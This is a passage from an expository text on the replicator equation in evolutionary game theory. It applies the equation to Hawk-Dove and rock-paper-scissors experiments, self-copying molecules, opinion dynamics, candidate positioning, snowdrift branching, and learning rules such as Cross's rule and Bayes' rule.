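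The replicator equation implies that even a slight lead in Hawks at the start decides which half becomes Hawkish, and the random starting options allowed a test of this. When one half started above two thirds Hawks and the other below, the start clearly mattered. The halves ended in their roles from the previous period in 17 of 19 cases when the start matched those roles, but in only 9 of 20 when it reversed them. When both halves started on the same side of two thirds, a lead had no detectable effect. This fits a looser rule under which the better-paying option spreads at some unspecified speed. Any such rule has the same end points in Hawk-Dove, so the experiment is good evidence for the four cases and for the effect of splitting a population, but weak evidence for the exact formula.

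The individual choices also bear on the ambiguity about mixtures. In the one-population periods, the share of Hawks stayed close to two thirds, but many students seemed to specialise, some mostly playing Hawk and others mostly Dove. A steady and apparently balanced population therefore contained people who had settled on opposite options.

### Rock-paper-scissors

With three or more types, the shares may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, each type beats one other type and loses to the third. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, rock's payoff is scissors' share minus paper's share, and similarly for the other two. The average payoff is always zero. If the shares of rock, paper and scissors are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, rock's payoff is zero, so its share is momentarily constant, while paper's share grows at 0.25 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.0625 and scissors' share shrinks at the same rate. As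 paper becomes common, rock declines and scissors recovers, and then paper declines.

The three growth rates always add up to zero, so the product of the three shares never changes. The shares therefore circle the point where each is one third, without spiralling in or out. From this starting point, each share swings between 0.19 and 0.50 forever. If a win raises a type's payoff by more than a loss lowers it, the product rises and the shares spiral in to the balance point. In the opposite case, they spiral out towards the edges, where one type at a time has a share close to 1.

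Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, looked for these cycles in groups of eight students, who could choose any mix of the three options and change it during three-minute periods. They used three versions of the game with the same balance point, a quarter each for rock and paper and a half for scissors. Theory predicted inward spirals for one version and lasting cycles in opposite directions for the other two.

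When the software made the students' mixes change gradually, the group average did cycle, about ten times in a typical three-minute period and in the predicted direction in all three versions. The cycles were larger in the two unstable versions. But as with Hawk-Dove, the replicator equation got the size of the movement wrong. It predicts that the cycles die out in the stable version and reach the edges in the unstable ones. In the experiment, the group stayed about 0.1 from the balance point in the stable version, and the cycles did not reach the edges in the unstable ones. Cason and colleagues found a better fit with a rule under which people move towards the currently best option but make mistakes in picking it.

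### The growth exponent

A single number is often enough to say whether being common helps or hurts. Suppose the number n of individuals of a type grows at the rate

rate of change of n = k × n^p

where k is a constant for each type and p is the growth exponent, the same for all types. Each individual then contributes k × n^(p − 1), which is the type's payoff. If the total population stays constant, shares can replace headcounts, and the payoff that goes into the replicator equation is

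f_i = k_i × x_i^(p − 1)

With p = 1, payoffs are fixed regardless of shares. With p = 2 and every k equal to 1, payoffs equal shares, as in the coordination game. With p = ½, the payoff is k divided by the square root of the share, so a type's payoff rises as it becomes rarer.

The table shows what this means for a common type A with k = 1 and a rare type B with k = 2.

| p | Payoff of A at a share of 0.9 | Payoff of B at a share of 0.1 | Outcome |
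|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.05 | 6.32 | A settles at 0.2 and B at 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | B takes over |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | A takes over |

Below 1, all the types coexist, and their final shares do not depend on where they started. Setting two payoffs equal gives the balance

x_i / x_j = (k_i / k_j)^(1 / (1 − p))

With p = ½, the ratio of the shares is the square of the ratio of the constants, so B, with twice A's constant, is four times as common as A. As p rises towards 1, the exponent 1 / (1 − p) grows and the better type's share gets closer to 1. When p is above 1, the same formula gives a tipping point. With p = 2, B's tipping point is a share of one third, so B would win if it started with 40% of the population. "The common type wins" is therefore strictly true only when the constants are equal, because otherwise a better type can win from a large enough minority.

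Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, trace this classification to Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith, who were modelling molecules that copied themselves before life began. The three cases are called "survival of everybody" for p below 1, survival of the fittest for p = 1 and "survival of the common" for p above 1. The world's human population has grown roughly as if p were 2, but the work focused mainly on exponents below 1. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1997), in *From Replicators to Reproducers*, argued that the first molecules to copy themselves from a template would have multiplied more slowly than exponentially. Models of biased listening contain a similar number, the bias exponent, which sets how strongly a person's present opinion weights what they hear.

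Chemists have made many molecules of this kind, and most of them grow with an exponent close to ½. *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators* (Meszéna and Szathmáry, 2001) explains why. A single strand serves as a template for a new one, and the two tend to stick together. Neither can be copied while they are paired. Pairs form at a rate proportional to the square of the number of single strands and fall apart at a rate proportional to the number of pairs. When the two rates balance, the number of pairs is proportional to the square of the number of single strands. If most strands are in pairs, the number of single strands is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of the total. Only single strands make copies, so the growth rate is roughly proportional to that square root too.

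But slower growth allows coexistence only if crowding by one type holds back that type more than the others. If strands of different types stick to each other as readily as to their own kind, every type's growth slows with the total number of strands, so the ratio between the types' payoffs stays fixed and the fitter type wins, as it would with p = 1.

Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, raise a further objection to "survival of everybody". When p is below 1, the formula k × x^(p − 1) gives a type an unlimited payoff as its share approaches zero, so no type can die out. Real molecules have a maximum copying rate, and a very rare type seldom meets its own kind, so it grows exponentially at a finite rate. In a model that follows the single and paired strands explicitly, Kovács and colleagues found that only a limited number of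 types can coexist. A type goes extinct if its growth rate when rare is below the turnover rate of the whole system.

The difference matters most when a type that grows exponentially competes with one that does not. Sakref and Rivoire (2023), in *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts*, observed that the slower-than-exponential type can drive out the exponential one, while the reverse is in principle impossible. Under the simple formula with p = ½ and k = 2, the slower-than-exponential type's payoff is at least 2 at any share, so it excludes an exponential type with a fixed payoff of 1. If k is 1 and the fixed payoff is 2, it still keeps a quarter of the population. In the model by Kovács and colleagues, by contrast, an exponential type can eliminate competitors that, even when rare, grow more slowly than it does. Where it coexists with them, it absorbs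 any increase in the total concentration, and theirs stay the same.

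## Opinions as competing types: uniform or split populations

If people compare how well they and others are doing and copy those who do better, opinions that benefit their holders will spread. The replicator equation then applies, with copying in place of births and deaths.

Suppose 52% of a town supports closing the main street to cars, and the more common opinion is the better one to hold. Support then grows to 100%, while opposition falls to 0%. The shares of the two opinions are now as far apart as possible, which may seem paradoxical because the whole town agrees.

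The explanation is that a gap between shares is not a gap between people. If x is the share of supporters, two residents chosen at random disagree with probability 2x(1 − x). In terms of the gap between the two shares, g = 2x − 1, this is

chance of disagreement = (1 − g²) / 2

In a single population choosing between two opinions, people disagree less as the gap between the opinions' shares widens. The chance that two randomly chosen people disagree falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.18 when one opinion has 90% support, and to zero when everyone holds it.

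A population can split when its groups copy only their own members. Suppose the town has two equal districts, residents copy only within their own district, and support starts at 60% in the north and 40% in the south. The same rule then takes support to 100% in the north and zero in the south. The chance that a random northerner and a random southerner disagree rises from 52% to 100%, while the chance that two random northerners disagree falls from 48% to zero. Support in the town as a whole stays at 50% throughout, so a survey that reported only the total would not show the split.

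### The majority game

*N-player game formulation of the majority-vote model of opinion dynamics* (Soares and Fontanari, 2024) works out the single-population case in detail. Each person holds opinion A or B, and neither opinion has value of its own. A person's payoff depends on a discussion group made up of that person and N − 1 others drawn at random. The payoff is w if their opinion is in the majority and a lower value l if it is in the minority. In a tie, an A holder gets w with probability κ and a B holder with probability 1 − κ, so κ above one half means a bias towards A.

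A randomly chosen person then compares their payoff with that of another randomly chosen person, who has their own discussion group. If the other person did better, the first adopts their opinion with a probability proportional to the difference. Since there are only two possible payoffs, this probability is always 0 or 1.

The replicator equation follows in a few steps. Let p_A be the chance that an A holder gets the higher payoff, and p_B the same for a B holder. A B holder switches to A if they lost and the person they looked at was an A holder who won, which happens with probability (1 − x) × x × p_A × (1 − p_B). A switch the other way has probability x × (1 − x) × p_B × (1 − p_A). When one is subtracted from the other, the terms with p_A × p_B cancel, which leaves

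rate of change of x = x × (1 − x) × (p_A − p_B)

This is the replicator equation for two types, with w = 1 and l = 0. Other values of w and l change only the units of time.

In groups of four with no bias, the payoff difference is (2x − 1) × (1 + x(1 − x) / 2), which is at most an eighth larger than in the coordination game where payoffs equal shares. When 52% hold A, an A holder wins 71% of the time and a B holder 66%. Each person gets on average one chance to reconsider per unit of time. Starting from 52%, A's share reaches 60% after 2.9 units, 90% after 6.3 and 99% after 8.9.

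Soares and Fontanari also simulated finite populations. Runs with 10,000 people that started at 52% differed noticeably from each other, while runs with 100,000 followed the equation. An even split does not last, because chance soon tips it one way. The time until one opinion takes over grows only with the logarithm of the population size. By their fitted formula, 3,200 people who start evenly divided take about 16 units of time on average to agree, and about 8 if one opinion starts with a quarter of the population.

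Their model is a version of an older one by the physicist Serge Galam, in which everyone in the minority of a discussion group switches at once. Without bias, the two models have the same end points and the same tipping point of one half. With bias, their outcomes can differ. In groups of two with κ = 0.6, A always wins in Galam's model, but in the game it wins only if it starts above 1 − κ, or 40%. The replicator equation describes one kind of copying, and a slightly different rule can change which opinion wins.

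The outcome changes when some people do not copy others and so never change their minds. In Galam's model, the share of such people is constant. In the game, they eventually make up the whole population, which is split between the two opinions.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Preference and Equivocators on Opinion Dynamics with Evolutionary Game Framework*, studied the case where disagreement is rewarded instead of agreement. When two people each get 1 for holding different opinions and 0 for holding the same one, the population settles at an even mixture, like the Hawks and Doves in a single population. An extra payoff of 0.2 for opinion A moves the mixture to 60% A. If agreement is rewarded, the same bonus lowers A's tipping point to 40%. The even mixture has the largest possible chance of disagreement, but everyone in it still holds one of the two original opinions. Showing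 a population leave the middle requires a model that includes a middle opinion.

### Candidates who copy winners

Tomlinson, Namjoshi and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Electoral Success*, applied the replicator equation to positions on a scale from 0 to 1. They started from Hotelling and Downs's standard argument in political science that, if voters choose the nearest candidate, two candidates who only want to win should both take the median voter's position. In many countries that elect whoever gets the most votes, however, the two main parties stand well apart.

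Tomlinson and colleagues replaced strategic candidates with imitators. Voters are spread evenly over the scale and vote for the nearest candidate. In each generation there are many separate elections, each with k candidates, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Every candidate in the next generation copies the position of a randomly chosen winner. The density of candidates at position x therefore changes according to

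new density at x = old density at x × k × (chance that a candidate at x wins)

One of the k candidates wins each election, so the average chance of winning is 1 / k. If the payoff is the chance of winning, multiplying by k is the same as dividing by the average payoff, so the rule is the discrete form of the replicator equation.

If the starting distribution of candidates is symmetric, includes some near the centre and has no positive fraction of them at exactly the same position, the candidates provably converge to the centre when each election has two, three or four of them. They do not converge to the centre when each election has five or more.

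In the simplest case, with two candidates, the one closer to the centre wins, so the winner is outside the middle half of the scale only if both candidates are. If positions start evenly spread, the fraction of candidates outside the middle half falls from 1/2 to 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256 over three generations.

With three candidates, a central position can be a handicap. If they stand at 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, the middle one gets only the voters nearest to 1/2, a sixth of the total, and the others get five twelfths each. A candidate with a rival on each side, whom Tomlinson and colleagues call flanked, gets half the distance between those rivals.

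The proof for five or more candidates depends on the case where all of them stand between 1/4 and 3/4. No two are then more than half the scale apart, so a candidate with rivals on both sides gets less than a quarter of the vote. The leftmost candidate gets everyone to their left, which is more than a quarter, and the rightmost likewise gets more than a quarter from the right, so only these two can win.

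With five or more candidates in a race, the candidates cannot keep gathering at the centre. If they did, almost all of them would eventually stand between 1/4 and 3/4, and only the leftmost or rightmost candidate in a race would win. These two usually stand on opposite sides of the centre and further from it than the average candidate. The next generation copies the winners, so it would move away from the centre.

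The number five comes from a calculation. If all candidates start between 1/4 and 3/4, a candidate exactly at the centre wins only if all the rivals are on the same side. Each rival is equally likely to be on either side, so this happens with probability (1/2)^(k − 2).

| Candidates per election | Chance that a centre candidate wins | Average chance of winning | Density at the centre each generation |
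|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | × 2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | × 1.5 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | unchanged |
| 5 | 1/8 | 1/5 | × 0.625 |
| 6 | 1/16 | 1/6 | × 0.375 |

The centre has a payoff advantage with two or three candidates in each race and a disadvantage with five or more. With five, the density at the centre after ten generations is below 1% of its initial value. With four, the borderline case, the density at the exact centre stays the same, but the distribution still converges on it, very slowly, as candidates pile up in two spikes, one on each side, that move ever closer to the centre. If candidates start evenly spread between 1/4 and 3/4 and each race has five or more, the whole region from 0.34 to 0.66 empties.

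Nobody has proved in general where the candidates end up when there are five or more. Tomlinson and colleagues simulated 100,000 elections in each of 200 generations and repeated this 50 times for each number of candidates. With five, six or seven candidates, they tended to form two clusters, near 1/4 and 3/4.

A rough argument explains why the clusters settle near 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose there are clusters at p and 1 − p, and each has at least two candidates in a given race. The outermost candidate on either side gets about p of the vote, and the innermost gets half the distance between the clusters, or ½ − p. If p is above 1/4, the outermost candidates do better and the clusters move out. If p is below 1/4, the innermost do better and the clusters move in.

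The simulation results are less clear-cut than the theorem. The main runs kept the distribution symmetric by flipping each copied position to the other side of the centre with probability one half. Without this step, the two clusters were sensitive to chance when there were six or seven candidates. With eight candidates, four clusters formed instead of two, and nobody has explained why.

In a 2025 version, Tomlinson and colleagues tested how much the dividing line between four and five candidates depends on the model's details. It held when voters were concentrated in the middle, when candidates remembered the last two or three generations, and when they made small copying errors. The researchers also proved that it holds when a small fraction of candidates take random positions. But when candidates copied either of the top two finishers, races with three or four candidates also produced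 two clusters. If enough candidates start at exactly 1/2, everyone ends there however many run.

Tomlinson and colleagues see this as a possible mechanism for Duverger's law, the observation that such voting systems tend to produce two parties. But the clusters appear only when at least five candidates run. If each cluster became a party with one candidate, every race would have two candidates, and in the same model they would move back towards the centre.

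It is also questionable whether the outcome is polarisation in the sense of groups near opposite ends. The voters never move, and candidates who start evenly scattered become less spread out as they split, because the extremes empty along with the middle. Clusters at exactly 1/4 and 3/4 have a spread of 0.5, compared with 0.58 for an even scatter.

### Branching

Under the replicator equation, a missing type stays missing, so biologists add occasional small random changes to individuals' positions. For some payoffs, a uniform population first moves to a certain point and then splits into two groups. Biologists call this evolutionary branching.

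Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004), in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, showed this for a game called the continuous snowdrift game. Two people are stuck behind a snowdrift and each decides how much effort to put into clearing it. Both benefit from the total effort, but each pays for their own. If one person invests x and the other y, the first gets

B(x + y) − C(x)

where B is the benefit and C the cost. The simplest version that branches has curves with a squared term, B(s) = b1 × s + b2 × s² and C(x) = c1 × x + c2 × x².

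Investments range from 0 to 1, and b1 = 6, b2 = −1.4, c1 = 4.56 and c2 = −1.6. If everybody invests x, someone who invests slightly more gains at the rate 1.44 − 2.4x per unit of extra investment. This rate is positive when x is below 0.6 and negative when x is above it, so small changes bring the population to 0.6 from either side.

At 0.6 the first-order gain from a small change in investment is zero, but someone who invests y when everyone else invests 0.6 still does better than the rest by 0.2 × (y − 0.6)². An investment of 0.5 or 0.7, for example, earns 0.002 more than 0.6 does. The population has evolved to a point where investing the same as everyone else is the worst local choice, so newcomers on both sides can spread.

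The two groups' investments then diverge until one group invests everything and the other nothing. These two types have a stable mixture of 59% full investors and 41% non-investors. Everyone now gets a payoff of 2.69, down from 3.02 when they all invested 0.6.

EvoLudo, an online tutorial that Hauert wrote on the model, derives the general condition for branching:

2 × b2 < c2 < b2 < 0

The first inequality makes the population converge to a single point, and the second makes it split there. Both curves must flatten out, the cost curve more sharply than the benefit curve. Because b2 is negative, a person's effort is worth less when others already do a lot, so people who do a lot and people who do little each benefit from the other's presence. Because c2 is more negative still, a large effort has such a low cost per unit compared with a moderate one that specialising gives a higher payoff.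 Other curves can also produce branching, and with some of them the upper group settles below the maximum effort.

Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, treated the changes as imitation with small errors and confirmed the condition. They also analysed a population already divided into two groups, which move apart or together at speeds proportional to (b2 − c2) times the distance between them. If b2 is greater than c2, the split is self-reinforcing. If b2 is smaller, as it always is when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, full investors and non-investors drift towards each other and merge at a moderate level. The same payoffs could give a permanent mixture in a model that allowed only the two extremes, so some splits exist only because the model excludes intermediate levels.

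The models so far assume that people meet at random, so branching does not require like-minded people to seek each other out. *Spatial social dilemmas promote diversity* (Hauert and Doebeli, 2021) extends the analysis to populations where people interact mainly with neighbours.

Branching is the clearest case of a uniform population splitting towards both ends of a scale. But it depends on a payoff for being unlike others, while the majority game rewards being like them. Branching is therefore a better model of how a campaign comes to have a few tireless organisers and many passive supporters than of how its supporters and opponents came to disagree.

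### Copying without payoffs

All of these models assume that people, or at least candidates, notice who does better. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Opinions with few disciples can win in the dynamical directed networks*, found the replicator equation in a model where nobody makes this comparison. Their model is based on the voter model, in which a person occasionally adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen person they listen to.

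In Wang and Wu's network, every link runs from a student to a teacher, and only the student can learn from the other. There are two opinions, + and −. At each step, either one person updates their opinion or one link comes up for review. A link under review breaks with probability k(++), k(+−), k(−+) or k(−−), where the first sign is the student's opinion and the second is the teacher's. After a break, one of the two finds a new partner at random. Wang and Wu assumed that people change links much more often than opinions, as Twitter users do, so the network has time to settle between changes of opinion.

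In the simplest case, the chance that the student rather than the teacher reconnects is the same for all links. Once the network has settled, the number of links of each type is proportional to the student opinion's share times the teacher opinion's share, divided by that type's breaking probability, so links that seldom break accumulate.

Suppose 60% of people hold + and 40% hold −, and links break with probability 0.1 between people who agree and 0.3 between people who disagree. For a + student, teachers with + have weight 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 and teachers with − have weight 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33, so 18% of the student's teachers disagree with them. For a − student, teachers with − have weight 4 and teachers with + have weight 2, so 33% disagree. Of every 1,000 people who update, 133 of the 400 who hold − switch to +, and 109 of the 600 who hold + switch to −, so the majority gains 24 people.

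Multiplying the difference between the two flows by a positive quantity changes its speed but never its direction. Wang and Wu showed that the result is the replicator equation for this game:

| | Against + | Against − |
|---|---|---|
| + | k(+−) / k(++) | 1 |
| − | 1 | k(−+) / k(−−) |

The game is called emergent because its payoffs come from how the links behave, not from what people want. If the probabilities of reconnecting differ between types of link, the equation still has the replicator form, but the game has four players instead of two.

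If people drop those who disagree with them more readily than those who agree, both ratios are above 1 and the game is a coordination game. With ratios of 4 for + and 2 for −, opinion + takes over if it starts above 25%. In this model, a preference for like-minded company leads to consensus rather than two camps, because everyone still has some teachers from the other side, and people on the smaller side have more of them. If people instead prefer to keep links with those who disagree, both ratios are below 1 and the two opinions coexist.

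A separate emergent game with three players determines how many students an opinion's holders have. The two games can favour different opinions, which is why Wang and Wu's title refers to opinions with few disciples. On a network with one-way links, an opinion can take over even if its holders have fewer students.

### Three opinions and two camps

Two camps can survive if people on opposite sides do not copy each other. In *The stability of bi-polarization on dynamical directed graphs* (2025), Wang, Liu and Wu added a neutral opinion between + and −. People can move between neutral and either extreme, but not directly from one extreme to the other. Links between people with the same opinion break with probability K0, links between a neutral person and an extreme one with probability K1, and links between people at opposite extremes with probability K2.

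A link that breaks with probability K lasts 1 / K reviews on average. The emergent game uses these durations as payoffs, so a person's payoff is the average lifetime of links between them and their teachers:

| | Against + | Against neutral | Against − |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 1/K0 | 1/K1 | 1/K2 |
| Neutral | 1/K1 | 1/K0 | 1/K1 |
| − | 1/K2 | 1/K1 | 1/K0 |

Wang and colleagues proved that if links between neutral and extreme people break more easily than links between people who agree (K0 < K1), two camps are stable exactly when this game has an interior Nash equilibrium. This is a mixture of all three opinions in which nobody could get a higher payoff by changing their opinion alone. The equilibrium exists exactly when

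2 / K1 < 1 / K0 + 1 / K2

The reason is clearest when the camps are equal and few people are neutral. Almost all of a neutral person's teachers are at the extremes, so a neutral person who updates almost certainly leaves the middle. People in the camps become neutral only through their few neutral teachers. Under the condition, their links to those teachers are short-lived enough, compared with all other links, that the middle loses more people than it gains.

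| K0 | K1 | K2 | 2 / K1 | 1 / K0 + 1 / K2 | Two camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.33 | 8.33 | Stable |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.67 | 6.67 | Unstable |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 6.67 | 6.11 | Unstable |

Simulations with 100 people, 90 of whom started in two equal camps, agreed with all three rows. The neutral opinion died out in the first row, and everybody became neutral in the second.

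In the last two rows, the opposite camps surprisingly do worse when links between them break more easily (0.9 instead of 0.6). Nobody learns anything across these links, so breaking them frees places that neutral teachers might fill.

The interior equilibrium is unstable. It is the tipping point between a population split into two camps and one where everyone is neutral, both of which are stable when the condition holds. In the first row it lies at 43% neutral and 29% in each camp. So the theorem describes when two existing camps last, not how they formed. When the condition fails, an even split does not last, but a sufficiently uneven one still can.

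The equality in the second row also connects this model with that of Deng and colleagues, who added a middle opinion to the game that rewards agreement. If the payoff is 1 for the same opinion, ½ between the middle and either extreme, and 0 between the extremes, then twice the middle payoff equals the sum of the other two. In their replicator equation, the middle opinion takes over a population with two exactly equal camps, however few people hold it at first.

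Wang and colleagues tested their condition on two sets of Twitter data, with retweets as the links between accounts. The first came from the 2016 US presidential debates. At the third debate, 58.3% of the 25,338 accounts supported Trump, 41.3% supported Clinton and 0.4% were neutral. The researchers estimated the breaking probabilities from how common each type of link was, which gives only their ratios, 0.52 to 6.37 to 25.61 for K0, K1 and K2. With these, the left side of the condition is 0.31 and the right side is 1.96, so two camps should be stable. The two camps did persist across the three debates, while the neutral group shrank.

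The second data set covers the Italian debate about vaccination between 2019 and 2022. In August 2020, 35.6% of accounts opposed vaccines, 63.9% supported them and 0.5% were neutral. The ratios were 0.55 to 0.98 to 25.03, so the left side of the stability condition is 2.04 and the right side is 1.86. A split into two camps should therefore be unstable, and the shares of the three opinions did vary widely over the period.

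Both results fit the theorem, but two cases with known outcomes are a weak test. The estimates also assume that each network had settled by the date of the data. Most importantly, the result depends on K1, the probability of links between neutral and extreme accounts, and the American data included only about 100 neutral accounts. In the Italian data, a K1 just 10% higher would have reversed the prediction.

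## The same equation inside a single learner

The replicator equation also describes a single person who spreads her choices over several options and changes the mix as she learns which are more rewarding, without any births or copying between people. Her shares are the probabilities that she chooses each option. For the commuter they are 0.5 for cycling, 0.3 for the bus and 0.2 for the car, and each trip can change them a little.

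### Cross's rule

Cross (1973), in *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior*, used a simple rule of this kind to model how firms learn from their profits. It belongs to the stochastic learning theory that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller had developed in psychology. Suppose a learner picks option i and receives a reward r between 0 and 1. Her probabilities then change as follows:

new p_i = p_i + α × r × (1 − p_i)

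new p_j = p_j − α × r × p_j, for every other option j

The step size α is a positive number, usually small. The chosen option's probability rises by a fraction α × r of its distance from 1, and every other option's probability falls by the same fraction of its current value, so the total stays at 1. The reward can be money, comfort or, in some models of social networks, the approval of neighbours.

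Suppose the commuter's rewards are 0.2 for cycling, 0.4 for the bus and 0.3 for the car, which are the earlier payoffs divided by ten, and α is 0.1. If she takes the bus today, its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.328, while cycling falls from 0.5 to 0.48 and driving from 0.2 to 0.192. If she cycles instead, the probability of cycling rises to 0.51 even though it has the lowest reward, because under this rule any reward above zero makes the choice that produced it more likely.

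Cycling loses ground only on the days when she does something else. To find its average change, weight each possible change by its probability. With probability p_i she picks option i, which gains α × r_i × (1 − p_i). With probability p_j she picks another option j, and option i loses α × r_j × p_i. Together these give

expected change in p_i = α × p_i × (r_i − sum of p_j × r_j over all options)

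The sum is the average reward R, so

expected change in p_i = α × p_i × (r_i − R)

This is the replicator equation multiplied by a step size. In the example, R is 0.28, and the expected changes are −0.004 for cycling, +0.0036 for the bus and +0.0004 for the car. These are the rates for the three types of animal, divided by 100. The commuter never calculates an average or compares two options. The average reward appears in the equation because each option loses probability whenever another is rewarded.

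### From average steps to whole paths

Her probability of cycling changes by −0.004 on an average day, but on any actual day it rises by 0.01 if she cycles or falls by 0.02 if she takes the bus. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, asked when whole paths, and not just average steps, follow the replicator equation. They considered players who repeat a game and all learn by Cross's rule, so that each player's rewards depend on what the others have learned. In the limit where steps become ever smaller and more frequent, chance averages out, and the players' probabilities follow the replicator equation with one population for each player.

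In a working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin described conditions under which their learning model has the replicator equation as its limit. When these conditions fail, a second effect appears alongside the equation. They call it probability matching, the habit of choosing each option about as often as it succeeds instead of always choosing the best one.

As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents it, the theorem also guarantees only that the paths converge over any fixed finite time, and a longer time may need smaller steps. Ianni, in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Throught Reinforcement*, showed that the approximation can hold forever near a strict Nash equilibrium, where each player would do worse by changing option alone. There the equation and the learner both approach a single option. They can diverge when the equation predicts a lasting mixture.

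### Locking in

Suppose the bus and the car are equally good, and the commuter starts by taking the bus 70% of the time. Neither option has a payoff advantage, so under the replicator equation she keeps taking the bus 70% of the time. A real Cross learner's probability drifts, because a few bus trips in a row make further bus trips likelier, a few car trips do the opposite, and nothing pulls her back to 70%. The changes become small as her probability nears 0 or 1, and *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that a Cross learner who reaches either end stops changing altogether.

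Since the expected change in her probability of taking the bus is zero at every step, its average final value must equal its starting value. The final value is either 0 or 1, so she has a 0.7 chance of ending up always taking the bus and a 0.3 chance of ending up always driving. Genetic drift in a small population works the same way, and a standard approximation from genetics gives the time it takes. Starting from an even split, she settles on one option after roughly 140 trips if α × r is 0.1, and after about 14,000 if it is 0.01. Smaller steps delay the locking in but do not prevent it, which is why the theorem holds for any fixed time but not for ever.

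Suppose a town has 1,000 commuters with identical tastes who all start by taking the bus 70% of the time and the car 30%. Under the replicator equation, they all keep that mix. Under Cross's rule, about 700 end up taking only the bus and about 300 only the car. The town's average hardly changes, but its people move to opposite extremes, even though their rewards don't differ and they don't influence each other.

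Individuals can come to specialise in one choice even when the population stays in a stable balance. Suppose that many commuters choose between two roads, each of which is quicker when fewer people use it. The population settles near an even split, like the Hawks and Doves, but each commuter can still drift into always taking the same road. This may partly explain why many of the students who played Hawk-Dove in the laboratory specialised while the overall share of Hawks held steady.

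Locked-in people also respond less to new rewards. If one option becomes better than the other by a difference d, a person who chooses it with probability p changes that probability by α × p × (1 − p) × d on average. The population share therefore changes in proportion to the average of p × (1 − p). With the share at one half, that average is 0.25 if everyone is at 0.5, 0.09 if half are at 0.1 and half at 0.9, and zero if everyone has locked in. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* finds the same pattern in an infinitely large population, where the average shifts faster when more people have no clear preference.

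### Running totals

Chance plays no part if the learner can see what every option would have paid, including those she did not choose. She can then keep a running total S_i of the rewards of each option and set her probabilities by exponential weights:

p_i = (starting probability of i) × e^(S_i) / (sum of the same expression over all options)

The ratio of two probabilities is the starting ratio times e^(S_i − S_j), so its logarithm changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two current rewards, which is the ratio law of the replicator equation. Since the probabilities also add up to 1, this law determines the whole path, so the two rules give the same path. With rewards of 2, 4 and 3 per unit of time, the commuter's weights after one unit are 0.5 × e², 0.3 × e⁴ and 0.2 × e³. Dividing by their sum gives 0.153, 0.680 and 0.167, the same numbers as for the animals.

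The totals explain why such a learner is slow to change her mind. In the earlier example, a lead of 0.1 took 50 units of time to raise a share from 0.5 to 0.99. If that lead then reverses, she needs another 50 units to get back to an even mix. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, demonstrated a related problem in a game of rock-paper-scissors where one pairing had stakes six times higher than the others, and the high-stakes pairing changed every 3,000 steps. Two methods based on the replicator equation, one of them a form of exponential weights, adjusted more and more slowly after each change, partly because they averaged over the whole history. A rule in which an option's growth does not depend on its present share adjusted quickly.

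### Bayes' rule

Beliefs can follow the equation too. Suppose a resident is considering three hypotheses about closing the main street: that it would raise trade, leave it unchanged or lower it. She gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. She then reads that trade barely changed when a nearby town closed its own main street. If the three hypotheses had given this news probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, Bayes' rule gives

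new probability = old probability × likelihood / average likelihood

where the likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the news. The average is 0.28, and her new probabilities are 0.357, 0.429 and 0.214.

Bayes' rule is the discrete form of the replicator equation, with likelihood as the payoff. Hypotheses that predicted the news better than average gain probability, and a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there, like a type missing from a population. In *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026) credit Cosma Shalizi with this view and Marc Harper with extending it to continuous time. In the continuous form, the payoff is the logarithm of the likelihood, because multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms.

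Bayes' rule can make an opinion more extreme, but it does not by itself move two people to opposite extremes. Suppose Ana gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that closing the street would help the town, and Dan gives it 0.7. Both see evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true. Ana moves to 0.56 and Dan to 0.88. Both have moved in the same direction, and with enough evidence of this kind they would both approach 1, which is extreme consensus. They would move apart only if the same news had a different payoff for Ana than for Dan.

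Conversely, the payoffs in some games can be read as evidence. Take the coordination game in which the payoff is 1 for matching and 0 for failing to match. Let option A stand for the hypothesis that 73% of people choose A, and option B for the hypothesis that 73% choose B. The logarithms of 0.73 and 0.27 differ by 1, as the payoffs do. So when a person gradually shifts toward the option with the higher payoff, her mix of A and B changes just as a Bayesian's beliefs would if he were watching other people to find out which hypothesis is true.

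In the gift-giving game this is impossible. The payoff for not giving is 5 higher whatever the other player does, so the hypothesis for not giving would have to give every action of the other player a higher probability than the hypothesis for giving does. The probabilities under each hypothesis add up to 1, so they can't all be higher under one of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, with two options, payoffs can serve as log-likelihoods in this way only if neither option is always at least as good as the other and sometimes better. With three or more options, the condition is stricter.

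They also examine a payoff formula that can be read as evidence in every game, because it uses the logarithms of the other player's probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. Those logarithms are negative, so an option that is better against every action gets the lower payoff. In the gift-giving game, the givers would take over. So although the match with Bayes' rule is mathematically exact, it does not show that someone who follows rewards is reasoning well about the world.

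### Learners with adjustable scores

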